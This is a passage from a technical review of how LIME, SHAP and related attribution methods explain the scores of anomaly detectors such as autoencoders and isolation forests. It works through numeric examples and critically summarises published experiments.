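This shows what the point is abnormal compared with, which a local slope does not. For example, a handwritten digit that lies between the 2s and the 5s is compared separately with each group. However, the explanation describes the data more than the detector, because the classifier learns from labels rather than scores. Two detectors that label the same points as anomalous would get the same explanation, even if they computed their scores in quite different ways.

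On two synthetic datasets with known abnormal features, the contextual method had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94, against 0.80 and 0.79 for LIME. (F1 combines precision, the share of a method's chosen features that are correct, with recall, the share of correct features that it chooses.) LIME scored higher on data about Twitter spammers, 0.63 to 0.48. In that test the researchers added noise features and counted every original feature as correct, which favors methods that choose many features. LIME had higher recall (67% against 33%), but the contextual method had higher precision (91% against 60%). LIME explained a classifier trained to separate outliers from normal points, so the comparison doesn't show how well it explains anomaly scores.

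In *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2021) use all the normal data and explain all the anomalies at once. They create up to ten noisy copies of each anomaly, keep only those the detector also flags, and train a classifier to reproduce the detector's labels from at most ten features. The classifier also works on new data, and they can measure how well it imitates the detector. But because all the anomalies share one feature list, it may omit the features that make a particular anomaly unusual.

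### Replacing parts of the input

For images, LIME changes whole regions instead of single pixels. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, applied LIME to an autoencoder that inspects photographs of hazelnuts and screws. They divided each image into 100 regions of similar pixels and made 5,000 copies. In each copy they replaced randomly chosen regions with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then measured the mean squared difference between the copy and the original. The linear model predicts this difference from which regions they replaced.

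LIME's sampling is unnecessary with this definition. Replacing a region changes only the pixels in it, so the total difference is the sum of the differences in the replaced regions. Apart from its sign, each coefficient is the region's squared reconstruction error divided by the number of pixels in the image, which a program could calculate directly. LIME also explains a different quantity from the anomaly score that triggers the alarm, which is the largest difference at any single pixel.

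LIME's explanation depends heavily on how the image is divided into regions. For a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME mostly highlighted the edge of the nut. It located the hole better when the researchers drew the regions using the known outline of the defect, but that outline isn't available in practice.

AcME-AD does without a linear model. Zaccaria, Dandolo and colleagues (2024), in *AcME-AD*, move one feature at a time through its quantiles, from the lowest value in the data to the highest, and keep the other features fixed. They rescale the score so that the threshold is at 0.5 and combine four numbers for each feature:

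- how much the score varies as the feature moves (weight 0.3)
- whether it crosses the threshold (0.3)
- how small a move is enough to cross it (0.2)
- how high the original score is within the range that moving the feature produces (0.2)

Users can change the weights, which are a matter of judgement. An engineer can also see from the underlying scores which single change would have stopped the alarm.

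The method's weakness is that it changes only one feature at a time. For $(3,4)$, changing $X$ alone can lower the score only to 8, and changing $Y$ alone only to 9, both just below the threshold. At $(3.3,4.4)$, a point 10% further out, neither change is enough to bring the score below the threshold, so two of the four numbers are zero for both features. Many anomalies that break a correlation will be even harder to repair one feature at a time if several features are wrong.

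AcME-AD's main advantage is speed. On satellite data with 36 features, it explained ten points in 15 seconds, while Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also works on any model, took 686 seconds. The gap depends on the settings, as Kernel SHAP took 172 seconds when it used a quarter of the background rows.

### Does LIME give the same answer twice?

LIME's copies are random, so two runs on the same point can produce different explanations. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, measured this on classifiers, using 500 copies per explanation. They compared the top five features from repeated runs by dividing the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either. LIME's average score ranged from 0.65 to 0.77 across six datasets. Two lists that share four of their five features score 0.67, so typically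 about one feature in five changed between runs.

LIME's explanations vary more between runs on some tasks than on others. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, its explanations of detected faults were very consistent across runs. Its explanations of predicted energy use varied more, at least for a neural network and buildings near the boundary between two types. Anomaly scores are continuous, like predicted energy use, so the energy-use result may be the better guide to how LIME behaves on them.

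The simplest remedy is to use more copies. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes this as a trade-off between stability and speed. Too few copies may partly explain LIME's poor results in the WAND experiments, where Diop gave it far fewer detector runs than SHAP on synthetic data with 50 to 200 features.

Other remedies choose the copies more carefully. Chugh and colleagues' method, EAGLE, picks nearby copies that should most reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients. It raised the overlap to between 0.78 and 0.86, but on one dataset an explanation took 8.2 seconds instead of LIME's 0.11. LIME could probably have processed tens of thousands of copies in that time, so EAGLE makes most sense when the model itself is slow to run. GLIME, which draws copies near the point instead of down-weighting distant ones, reached 0.92 on one image dataset but was less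 stable than LIME on all four tables.

A third group of remedies replaces LIME's linear model with a non-linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a non-linear local model had lower and less variable error than LIME across kernel widths, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-shaped neural network. Non-linear models should suit anomaly scores, which often rise in every direction away from normal data. A quadratic model would fit the score in the running example perfectly at any width. However, these models no longer provide a single coefficient per feature to report.

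Using more copies removes only the random variation in LIME's results. With unlimited copies, LIME would always return 1.44 and 2.40 for $(3,4)$ at one kernel width, and 0 and 2 at another. The linear model's fit may not reveal such a dependence on settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested LIME with and without binning numerical features. The attributions changed, but $R^2$, the usual measure of fit, stayed almost constant.

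## How is SHAP adapted to autoencoders and isolation forests?

Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, is a regression like LIME. Instead of shifting the features slightly, though, it keeps some of them and replaces the rest. For a subset $S$ of the features, it keeps the observed values of the features in $S$, fills in the others from a background set of reference rows, and averages the detector's scores to get $v(S)$. It then looks for a constant $\phi_0$ and one number $\phi_i$ per feature that make

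$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

as small as possible. With these weights, the regression returns the Shapley values. If there are ten features, a subset of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five, because it shows most directly what a single feature does when it arrives alone or leaves alone. For the empty and the full subset the formula gives an infinite weight. Sarpong and Commey describe how the software handles this: it fixes $\phi_0$ at $v(\emptyset)$ and forces the contributions to add up to the rest of the score.

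In the running example, suppose the background set is a large sample of normal rows, whose average score is 2. Keeping $X=3$ and filling in $Y$ gives an average score of 20, and keeping $Y=4$ and filling in $X$ gives 18. The point itself scores 10, so the two contributions must add up to 8. The regression returns 5 for $X$ and 3 for $Y$. It fits the detector poorly, predicting a score of 7 when only $X$ is known and 5 when only $Y$ is known, both 13 too low. Yet 5 and 3 are the exact Shapley values for this background set. The exact decomposition gave 6 and 4 because it fills in the mean instead of sampled rows. So a poor fit does not indicate a wrong answer here, although it would with LIME.

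With many features, the software runs the regression on a sample of the subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that this needs fewer runs of the model than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately.

### Explaining a bad copy

The direct way to explain an autoencoder's alarm is to run Kernel SHAP on the total reconstruction error. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, tried this. In most cases, the features with the highest SHAP values were simply those with the highest reconstruction errors, which the autoencoder provides anyway. They saw this agreement as support for using SHAP. Their own method goes further and asks why the network copied those particular features badly, which they considered a more comprehensive explanation for experts. It has four steps:

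1. Rank the features by reconstruction error, $|x_i-\hat x_i|$.
2. Keep the top features that together make up a set share of the total error. They settled on 80% by trial and error.
3. For each feature kept, run Kernel SHAP on the network's copy $\hat x_i$ to see how the other features influenced it. Their background set had 200 rows.
4. Divide the other features into those that pushed the copy away from the true value, which "contribute" to the anomaly, and those that pulled it back, which "offset" it.

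Whether a feature contributes to an autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on both the sign of its SHAP value and whether the true value is above or below the reconstructed one. If the true value is higher, features with negative SHAP values contribute to the error because they pushed the reconstruction down. If the true value is lower, features with positive SHAP values contribute.

The smallest possible autoencoder for the running example compresses $X$ and $Y$ into one number. If it is linear and trained on enough data, it copies each point to the nearest point on the line along which the data vary most. It copies $(3,4)$ as about $(2.6, 4.2)$, which is more accurate than average, so this detector would not flag the point. It copies $(1.5,-1.5)$ as about $(-0.3,-0.4)$, with a squared error 11 times the average. $X$ accounts for 72% of that error, so both features are needed to reach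 an 80% share. The low $Y$ pulled the copy of $X$ down, away from 1.5, and the high $X$ pushed the copy of $Y$ up, away from $-1.5$. The explanation therefore attributes each feature's error to the other feature's value. This fairly describes a broken correlation, but it doesn't single out either value.

Antwarg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented prescription of a large amount of painkillers for a healthy 30-year-old who was recently in a car accident. The drug amount is 1 on their scale, but the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.01. The patient's age, clean medical history and previous prescription five days earlier lowered the reconstructed value, so they contribute to the anomaly, while the accident raised it and so offsets the anomaly. A list of reconstruction errors would have shown only that the drug amount, the doctor's name and the delay before the purchase were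 odd.

### How well did it work?

For the first test, Antwarg and colleagues generated a million rows with six features. Four were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other two were sums, $X_5=X_1+X_2$ and $X_6=X_3+X_4$. They made 5,000 anomalies by replacing $X_5$ or $X_6$ with a random number. They set the autoencoders' weights by hand instead of training them, so that one network reconstructed $X_5$ as $X_1+X_2$, another reconstructed $X_1$ as $X_5-X_2$, and so on. The method gave the expected explanation for all but seven anomalies, for which it missed one feature. With a larger background set, it explained those seven correctly too.

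The seven misses probably occurred because a feature whose value is near the background average has a SHAP value near zero, even if the network relies on that feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for a linear function, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average, provided the missing features are filled in independently.

Antwarg and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it named $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_5$, although only $X_5$ had been altered. For example, if $X_1$ is 0.35, $X_2$ is 0.24 and someone changes $X_5$ from 0.59 to 0.90, the network that reconstructs $X_5$ makes an error of 0.31. The network that reconstructs $X_1$ as $X_5-X_2$ returns 0.66, so it makes an error of the same size on $X_1$, which is unchanged. An explanation that named $X_5$ alone would have failed the test, so the test shows that the method finds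 the broken relation but not that it finds the altered value. No method could reliably identify the altered value from the relation alone, because a change in $X_1$ or $X_2$ could have produced the same mismatch.

They repeated the test with 22 yes-or-no features, where $X_5$ was true only if both $X_1$ and $X_2$ were, and $X_6$ was true if either $X_3$ or $X_4$ was. This time they trained the autoencoder instead of setting its weights. All the explanations matched the expected sets, so the method isn't limited to linear relations.

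The next test used real data on card payments and on network connections that included one type of attack. The researchers replaced a feature with random noise, trained the autoencoder, and checked how high the noise feature ranked in the explanations. They ran their procedure once with SHAP and once with LIME. SHAP ranked the noise features significantly lower than LIME did in every setting. The comparison is fair in that both versions used the same reconstruction errors and background set, but a low rank is not always correct, because random values are hard for an autoencoder to reconstruct and a noise feature could have raised some of the scores.

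Antwarg and colleagues took 400 anomalies from each dataset and replaced the values of the feature with the highest reconstruction error and the features that explained it. They used either each feature's mean or the autoencoder's reconstruction as the new value, then measured the anomaly score again. If the explanation is good, the score should fall.

| Features changed | Payments, mean | Payments, copy | Network, mean | Network, copy |
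|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Highest error only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Random set | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

Replacing the features selected with SHAP gave the lowest score among the explanation sets in every column. On the payment data, however, about 70% of the reduction came from the single feature with the highest error, which can be found without SHAP. Replacing random features also worked better on that data than replacing those selected with LIME. On the network data, replacing values with means raised the score for every feature selection method, although the paper reports a significant reduction for both datasets and both replacements. A mean can be a bad substitute because it may not fit the rest of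 the row.

The method was also tested at a large car manufacturer. An autoencoder scored 15,000 warranty claims, each with 1,000 features. The company's experts then had to decide which of the 114 most anomalous claims deserved further inspection, using coloured tables of contributing and offsetting features. The researchers interviewed four of the experts, who said that the tables showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones, although the display took a day to get used to. In over 85% of the claims, the top one to three explanatory features accounted for the anomaly. These results are encouraging, but no group worked without the explanations, so the trial can't show whether they improved the experts' decisions.

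### Following a point through an isolation forest

An isolation forest scores a point by how few cuts isolate it, and its trees make Shapley values much easier to compute. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the algorithm now usually called TreeSHAP. To find $v(S)$, the algorithm sends the point down the tree. At a cut on a known feature, it follows the branch the point belongs to. At a cut on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

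Suppose a small isolation tree, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, first cuts at $X=2$, leaving 10% of the training rows above the cut. It then splits those rows in half at $Y=3.5$. Points above both cuts, such as $(3,4)$, have a path length of 2. Points above only the first cut have an expected path length of 4, and all other points have an expected path length of 8.

- With neither feature known, the expected path length is $0.9\cdot 8+0.1\cdot 3=7.5$.
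- With only $X$ known, it is 3.
- With only $Y$ known, it is $0.9\cdot 8+0.1\cdot 2=7.4$.
- With both known, it is 2.

Averaging over the two orders gives $-4.95$ for $X$ and $-0.55$ for $Y$, which add up to $2 - 7.5 = -5.5$. If another tree cuts on $Y$ first, most of the reduction may be attributed to $Y$ instead. Each feature's value for the forest is the average of its values over all the trees.

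The SHAP values are negative because they explain the path length instead of the anomaly score. Bergþórsdóttir (2020) points out in *Local Explanation Methods for Isolation Forest*, a thesis on detecting money laundering, that the standard software combination explains path length. The feature with the lowest value did most to make the point anomalous, and a positive value means that a feature made the point look more normal. An analyst who ranks features by absolute size, as is usual for classifiers, can mistake a feature that made the point look normal for one that made it look anomalous.

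TreeSHAP tracks the proportion of subsets that reach each leaf instead of calculating $v(S)$ separately for every subset. Its results have no sampling error, and its running time for a tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that only the features tested on the way to a leaf matter for that leaf. An isolation tree grown on 256 rows usually stops at a depth of eight cuts, so at most eight features matter at each leaf, even if the data have a thousand.

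An even simpler method credits each cut with the change in expected path length as the point passes it. In the small tree this gives $-4.5$ for $X$ and $-1$ for $Y$. It uses only the order in which the tree happens to split on the features, and Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that it gives too little credit to cuts near the root. The bias would disappear with infinitely many fully grown random trees on yes-or-no features, but an isolation forest has a finite number of random trees, and they are usually not fully grown.

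### An alternative made for isolation forests

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*, proposed an attribution that uses no game theory. The version for single points, Local-DIFFI, follows the point through each tree and adds

$$\frac{1}{h_t}-\frac{1}{h_{\max}}$$

to a feature's total every time the path crosses a cut on that feature. Here $h_t$ is the length of the path in that tree and $h_{\max}$ is the height limit. It then divides each total by the number of cuts on that feature, since the forest may have picked some features more often by chance. With a height limit of 8, a path of two cuts adds 0.375 per cut, a path of six adds 0.042, and a path that reaches the limit adds nothing.

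All the cuts on a path get the same credit, even if one of them separated the point from nearly everything and another did almost nothing. In the small tree, $X$ and $Y$ would get equal credit. Only averaging over many trees can separate them, because an important feature appears more often in short paths. A later method, ExIFFI, weights each cut by how much it narrowed down the data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) describes the weight as the number of training rows before the cut divided by the number left on the point's side. That gives 10 for $X$ and 2 for $Y$, much closer to the Shapley values.

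Bergþórsdóttir's variant of DIFFI also accounts for this narrowing, along with the path length and the position of the cut. She tried adding the depth of the cut, but it made little difference, which makes sense because the forest picks features at random and a cut may be near the root by chance. The path-based attribution that Diop tested may have done poorly for the same reason, since it weighted each cut by $1/(\text{depth}+1)$ and ignored how many rows the cut removed.

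Carletti and colleagues compared Local-DIFFI with SHAP on synthetic points with two relevant features and four noise features. Both methods ranked the right features first for every anomaly the isolation forest detected. The test was easy because the anomalies had extreme values. Local-DIFFI took 0.023 seconds per point, compared with 0.221 for SHAP.

The speed advantage depends on how many rows each tree uses. Bergþórsdóttir found TreeSHAP slightly faster on average than her variant when each tree used 256 rows, at well under a tenth of a second per point. When each tree used all 100,000 rows, TreeSHAP took about 8 seconds and her variant about 1 second or less. On five synthetic datasets with known abnormal features, her variant had the best average accuracy, though the differences in AUC were small.

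Carletti and colleagues used real measurements of glass samples, treating window glass as normal and headlamp glass as anomalous. Headlamps contain aluminium as a reflective coating and barium for heat resistance, so these two elements should rank highest. Local-DIFFI ranked them highest for the vast majority of samples. SHAP ranked barium first but usually magnesium second, which the researchers counted against it.

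### When only the combination is unusual

Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) re-examined the glass data in *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions* and found that magnesium was also highly important for headlamp glass. SHAP's second choice was therefore probably not a mistake, and the expected answer was incomplete.

Their main concern was that DIFFI and SHAP attributions can fail to show an analyst whether an anomaly has unusual values in individual features or only an unusual combination of them. They created two synthetic datasets in which the anomalies lie near the point $(0,1)$. In one, all normal points lie near $(1,0)$, so either feature alone is enough to identify an anomaly. In the other, there are also normal points near $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so each of an anomaly's values is common and only the combination is unusual. DIFFI and SHAP gave both features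 similar importance in both datasets.

Shapley interactions add a number for each pair of features. For features $i$ and $j$ and a set $T$ of features already known, the basic quantity is

$$v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T),$$

which is the effect of learning both values minus the effects of learning each one separately. The interaction is a weighted average of this over different sets $T$. It was negative when either feature was enough, because the second value added little to the first, and positive when only the combination was unusual. The Mahalanobis interactions in the running example have the same pattern, with $-24$ for $(3,4)$ and $+4.5$ for $(1.5,-1.5)$. An extension of TreeSHAP computes the interactions exactly for isolation forests.

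On the glass data, Visser and colleagues measured how well each method ranked barium and aluminium above the other features. The average AUC was 0.81 for DIFFI, 0.84 for SHAP and 0.96 for the explanations with interactions, which also varied much less between samples. Separating out the interactions may therefore give a cleaner ranking of single features too, although the incomplete answer key makes these numbers less certain. Including interactions also makes the explanation longer. Nine features have 36 pairs and 100 features have 4,950, so an analyst would probably look only at the largest interactions.

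### Two applications from 2026

Proposals for auditing now often combine SHAP with an isolation forest. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions*, Lodhi (2026) built a dashboard for bank auditors and tested it on 10,000 synthetic transactions with four features, including 500 transactions with deliberately extreme values. The forest reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Transaction amount had the largest average SHAP value (0.412), followed by the number of transactions within 24 hours (0.287). Five professionals each reviewed explanations for 20 flagged transactions and rated the explanations' quality at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

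Lodhi writes that the attributions let auditors identify "the dominant driver of each anomaly flag", which is correct if it means the feature that contributed most to the score. But she also links the high value for frequency to "the behavioral signature of account takeover attacks". The dataset contained only extreme numbers and no attacks, so this interpretation can't have come from SHAP. The professionals particularly liked that the attributions gave them language for drafting audit findings, so the wording matters. A high rating shows that they found the explanations useful, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were correct.

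Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, simulated staff at eight healthcare providers opening patients' records. One of the two datasets had about 1,000 sessions, 200 of them designed to be suspicious. SHAP ranked "provider mismatch" (opening a record at a provider other than the patient's main one) first and the hour of access second. In one flagged session, a nurse had opened a record at 2:15 a.m., 18 days after the patient's discharge and at a different provider. All three facts contributed strongly to the score.

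Hoang accurately calls provider mismatch the most influential driver of the forest's anomaly scores. But she also takes the SHAP results as evidence that such features distinguish misuse from normal access. On this dataset the forest missed about 91% of the suspicious sessions, so the features that moved its scores were a poor guide to which sessions were suspicious. (The results for the simple rules she compared it with are also unclear, because the abstract gives their recall on the smaller dataset as 1.00 and the results section gives it as 0.00.) Hoang does advise interpreting SHAP cautiously because its values are sensitive to feature scaling and model structure.

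## What does SHAP put in place of a feature it removes?

The alarm in the running example already has two correct sets of Shapley values. They are 6 for $X$ and 4 for $Y$ when the mean replaces a missing feature, and 5 for $X$ and 3 for $Y$ when values from a large sample of normal rows replace it.

Shapley's formula does not specify what replaces a removed feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness theorem therefore means little in practice. It guarantees one answer for each value function, but there are many possible value functions.

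### Four value functions

Let $x_S$ be the known features of the point and $\bar S$ the set of unknown ones. Four common or proposed choices are:

- **Fixed baseline:** $v(S)=e(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$, where the unknown features take their values from one reference point $x'$, here the mean.
- **Marginal:** $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[e(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$, where they come from randomly chosen background rows, whatever the known values are.
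- **Conditional:** $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[e(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, which averages only over rows that share the known values.
- **Minimum:** $v(S)=\min_{y_S=x_S}e(y)$, the lowest score the detector can give while the known features stay fixed.

The table applies them to the point $(3,4)$, assuming Gaussian data.

| Value function | Neither known | Only $X$ known | Only $Y$ known | Both known | $\phi_X$ | $\phi_Y$ |
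|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 18 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Marginal | 2 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Conditional | 2 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The conditional row is the hardest to calculate. The score equals $x^2+(y-x)^2$. Among normal points with $X=3$, $Y$ has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so the average score is $9+1=10$. Among those with $Y=4$, $X$ has a mean of 2 and a variance of ½, and the average score is 9. $X$ therefore adds $10-2=8$ if it comes first and $10-9=1$ if it comes second, for an average of 4.5.

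When no feature values are known, the fixed baseline and the minimum both start from the mean, which scores 0. Their contributions therefore add up to 10, the difference between the alarm's score and that of a perfectly average point. The other two start from 2, the average score of normal data, so their contributions add up to 8 and measure how far the alarm's score is above a typical one.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal values are also the mean of the baseline values computed against each background row separately. For a linear model, using the average row as the baseline gives the same result. A squared distance is not linear, so 5 and 3 differ from 6 and 4.

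$X$ comes first in every row of the table, so an analyst who only wanted a ranking would not notice the difference. All four methods put the feature with the larger z-score first when there are two features and this detector is used, but their rankings can differ greatly with more features. An example is the earlier row $(0,\,1,\,2,\,2.2,\,2.5)$, whose five features are all strongly correlated.

| Value function | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
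|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | −5.1 | 9.9 | 15.3 | 24.8 |
| Marginal | −1.0 | −6.1 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| Conditional | 18.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Minimum | 19.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 11.2 |

The fixed baseline gives the first feature no credit, as before, but the conditional and minimum versions rank it first because it fits badly with the other four. All four rows contain exact Shapley values for the same detector and data.

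### Fill-in values that make the point stranger

Replacing $Y=4$ with its mean of 0 raises the score from 10 to 18, even though it seems like it should remove whatever was odd about $Y$. $Y$ normally follows $X$, so the artificial point $(3,0)$ breaks the correlation between them and is much more unusual than the point that set off the alarm.

Marginal averaging has the same problem. About 97% of the points exceed the alarm threshold when $X=3$ is kept and $Y$ is drawn from normal rows, and about 89% do when $Y=4$ is kept and $X$ is drawn. Adding the true value of $Y$ to $X=3$ lowers the average score from 20 to 10, so $Y$ receives a credit of −10 for removing a mismatch that the method created. With conditional values, the score stays at 10 and $Y$ receives 0 at that step.

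*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a simpler example. If a table records people's ages and whether they have a driving licence, marginal averaging can produce a record of a licensed driver under 16. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary. More generally, models can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones, so an explanation built from them may describe behaviour that never occurs in use.

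Rozenfeld's view of this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which one can partly fix, seems too mild for anomaly detectors. An ordinary model that gives a strange output for an impossible person is extrapolating badly, but a detector should give that person a high score. Even a perfect detector would therefore produce inflated values of $v(S)$ whenever the fill-in ignores correlations.

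### Letting the unknown features adjust

In *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) designed the minimum specifically for anomaly scores. They wanted $v(S)$ to measure how anomalous the known features are when the others are set to make them look as normal as possible. The stand-in values must therefore depend on both the data point and the set of known features, whereas Antwarg and colleagues use the same background set for every alarm.

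In the running example, keeping $X=3$ lets $Y$ move to 3, and the score falls to 9. Keeping $Y=4$ lets $X$ move to 2, and the score falls to 8. The original point is always one of the candidates, so $v(S)$ can never exceed the original score. Fixing another feature can never lower the minimum, so no feature gets a negative contribution. That rules out results like −10 for a repaired mismatch, but it also means the method can't show that a feature made a point look more normal.

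The full definition restricts the search to a neighbourhood of the original point. Without some restriction, a heating device with one bad reading might be compared with a device in cooling mode. Since a suitable neighbourhood is hard to choose for every point, Takeishi and Kawahara replace it with a penalty and look for a local minimum of

$$e(y)+\frac{\gamma}{|\bar S|}\sum_{i\in\bar S}\frac{(y_i-x_i)^2}{x_i^2},\qquad y_S=x_S.$$

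The second term grows as the unknown features move away from their observed values, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. Because this 2020 formula divides by $x_i^2$, a feature whose observed value is exactly zero can't move at all. In standardised data, this applies to any feature observed at its mean.

A separate search for each of the $2^d$ sets of features would still take too long. Their algorithm uses a shortcut:

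1. Search for a nearby low score with no feature fixed, then with each feature fixed on its own. This takes $d+1$ searches.
2. Draw random sets of features, as Kernel SHAP does. They used 2,048 sets plus two for every feature.
3. For each set, fill in the unknown features with the average of the relevant solutions from the first step, and run the detector on the result.
4. Fit Kernel SHAP's regression to these scores and read off the contributions.

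For $(3,4)$, with a negligible penalty, the search with nothing fixed ends at $(0,0)$ and the search with $X$ fixed ends at $(3,3)$. If only $X$ is known, the shortcut sets $Y$ to 1.5, halfway between 0 and 3. This reintroduces some of the artificial mismatch, so the score there is 11.25 instead of the true minimum of 9. The final contributions are about 5.6 and 4.4, close to the exact 5.5 and 4.5.

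On a table with nine features and a neural detector, the shortcut cut the time to explain one point from 1,070 seconds to 18, with the same accuracy. The searches need the gradient of the score, so they suit autoencoders and density models. An isolation forest's score changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the method can't be applied to it directly.

### How well did the minimum work?

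Takeishi and Kawahara published their test results in the revised version of *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2023). They used six datasets and four anomaly scores: one from a Gaussian mixture (a density made of several Gaussians), two from a variational autoencoder, and one from a network that combines an autoencoder with a mixture. They altered one feature in normal rows by one to two standard deviations and checked where each method ranked that feature. In the one dataset with yes-or-no features, they flipped a value instead.

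The measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a method's scores over all rows. A method scores 1 for a row if it ranks the altered feature first, ½ if second and 0.1 if tenth. The table shows the results for the Gaussian mixture. Kernel SHAP appears twice, once with eight cluster centres from the training data as its background set and once with the eight training rows nearest to the point.

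| Dataset | Features | Each feature's own score | Kernel SHAP, cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, nearest rows | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| BreastW | 9 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| U2R | 10 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Lympho | 59 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Arrhythmia | 274 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

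On Musk, a dataset of molecules, the minimum scored 0.97 and Kernel SHAP with cluster centres scored 0.20. The minimum also beat this version of Kernel SHAP in all 24 combinations of dataset and score. Replacing the cluster centres with the nearest rows raised Kernel SHAP's result on Musk from 0.20 to 0.92. On U2R, a dataset of network attacks, the same change put Kernel SHAP slightly ahead of the minimum, at 0.90 against 0.86. Across the 24 combinations, the minimum beat the nearest-row version 12 times, lost 11 times and tied once. Four of the minimum's 12 wins came from Lympho, where both versions of Kernel SHAP did no better than random guessing and the test set had only six normal rows.

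Both versions used Kernel SHAP's weighting and regression, so most of the gap came from what replaced the missing features. Someone who already uses Kernel SHAP on anomaly scores can probably get much of the benefit by choosing background rows close to each alarm. This requires access to the detector's training data, which the minimum does not need.

Scoring each feature separately sometimes works almost as well as the minimum. For the autoencoder's reconstruction error, ranking the features by their own errors gave an average of 0.81 over the six datasets, compared with 0.83 for the minimum. The simpler method fell behind on the Gaussian mixture, where each feature's own score ignores correlations. No method did well on the combined network, where the minimum scored only 0.17 on the largest table.

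Takeishi and Kawahara also tried real anomalies, for which the right answer was unknown. To get a reference answer, they trained a classifier on labelled normal and anomalous rows and used Kernel SHAP to find which feature mattered most to it. They kept only the cases where one feature clearly mattered most, which left three datasets. With the Gaussian mixture, the minimum's agreement with this reference was 0.91 on Thyroid but only 0.04 on Musk. A much simpler ranking, by how far each feature moved in the search with nothing fixed, scored 0.64 on Musk. The researchers could not explain this result. The reference itself depended on Kernel SHAP's fill-in values, so a low score doesn't show whether the method or the reference was wrong.

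They write that "a rigorous localization requires a causal model of a target system", where localisation means finding the features that are truly at fault. They describe their own task as a relaxed version, useful for getting partial clues.

### A normal sensor can share the blame

Taking correlations into account has its own drawback. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) sets $v(S)$ to the negative log-density of the known features. For Gaussian data, this is half the minimum score plus a term that doesn't depend on the readings, so the negative log-density and the minimum score behave alike.

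One simulation used two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and an error in the second sensor only. The first sensor was flagged whenever its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As the error grew, the probability of wrongly flagging the first sensor approached 1. Testing the first sensor by its own score avoided this, because that score doesn't depend on the second sensor.

The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose $X$ is at its mean of 0 and a faulty sensor reports $Y$ as 5. The score is 25, and the minimum assigns 6.25 of it to $X$. If the sensor reports 10, the score is 100 and $X$ gets 25. The fixed baseline gives $X$ zero in both cases. Under the minimum, $Y$ still gets three times as much as $X$, so a ranking would put the faulty sensor first. The problem comes from comparing each contribution with a threshold separately, which assumes that a large contribution always means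 a bad reading.

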